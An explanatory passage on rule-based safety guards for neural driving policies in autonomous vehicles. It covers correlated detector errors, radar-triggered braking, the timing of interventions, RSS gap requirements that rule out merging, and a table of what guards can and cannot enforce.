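A guard that reads the network's detections can miss the same obstacles as the network. Suppose a network proposes a dangerous path once every 1,000 km, and the guard misses 1 per cent of obstacles. If the errors are independent, a dangerous path gets through once every 100,000 km. But if the guard relies on the same detector as the network, and half of the dangerous proposals arise because that detector missed an obstacle, one gets through about every 2,000 km.

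Patiño Idarraga and colleagues reduced this risk by letting radar trigger braking for any solid object on the planned path, even if the cameras hadn't recognised it. In one test, the policy mistook a painted wall for open road, and the guard stopped the car. Radar can't detect the colour of a traffic light, however, so the red-light rule still depends on the network's map and detector. Retraining those parts could weaken the guard even if its code stays the same, so the team has to freeze them or retest the guard.

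A guard's interventions also change what the network encounters next. A guard that brakes for an unrecognised object may leave the car stopped halfway across a junction, a position that is rare in recordings of good driving. In one of the Fail2Drive tests, the policy planned a path into the oncoming lane. The guard permitted no command that would continue that path and could not propose a better one, so it stopped the car until time ran out. On a real road, other traffic may endanger a car stopped in such a place. Engineers have to test the network and guard together because tests of the network alone never include the situations that the guard's interventions create.

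The timing of interventions also matters. *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving* (2026) replays a recorded scene in which a vehicle enters from the side as the car approaches a red light. A learned policy crashed, but three brief corrections to its path prevented the collision. When the researchers removed either of the first two corrections and kept the timing of the others fixed, the car crashed again. Without the third, it passed with less clearance. An evaluator who counted only prevented collisions would call the third correction unnecessary, although it added a margin. This is only one scene, and the guard itself would need testing because it relied on neural networks to judge when to intervene.

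Excessive caution can rule out whole manoeuvres. If a guard required the 79 m from the RSS example both ahead of and behind a merging car, a car 4.5 m long would need a gap of about 163 m. Drivers who keep two seconds apart at 108 km/h leave 60 m, so the car would never merge into such traffic. Even with 39 m on each side, it would need about 83 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge the problem and say a rule would be useless if it let a car change lanes only when nobody else had to adjust.

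Courtesy is even harder to write as a limit. A driver who opens a gap for a merging car considers how long that car has waited, whether the slip road is about to end, and who is close behind. A car could keep every distance RSS requires and never let anyone in. It would cause no accident by RSS's definition, but other drivers might respond by forcing their way in.

### What a guard covers

The division between guard and network runs through most capabilities, with part of each on either side:

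| Part of driving | What a guard can enforce | What still needs evidence about the network |
|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle | A minimum distance, for assumed braking rates | Smooth driving without needless interventions |
| Red lights | Stopping when it receives a red signal | Recognising the light, if the guard uses the network's detector |
| Passing a cyclist | A minimum gap, and no crossing of the line unless the oncoming lane is clear | Choosing when to wait and when to pass |
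| Merging | Minimum gaps ahead and behind | Finding a gap, showing intent, letting others in |
| A police closure | Stopping for a detected obstacle | Understanding that the road is closed |
| Completing the journey | Nothing | All of it |

The five rules on TFv6 cover less than the middle column does, since none of them sets a passing distance or keeps the car in its lane. A team could add rules for both, but staying behind the cyclist in the 3.5 m lane would always be allowed. A network that never passed would therefore satisfy every rule while holding up traffic until the lane widened.
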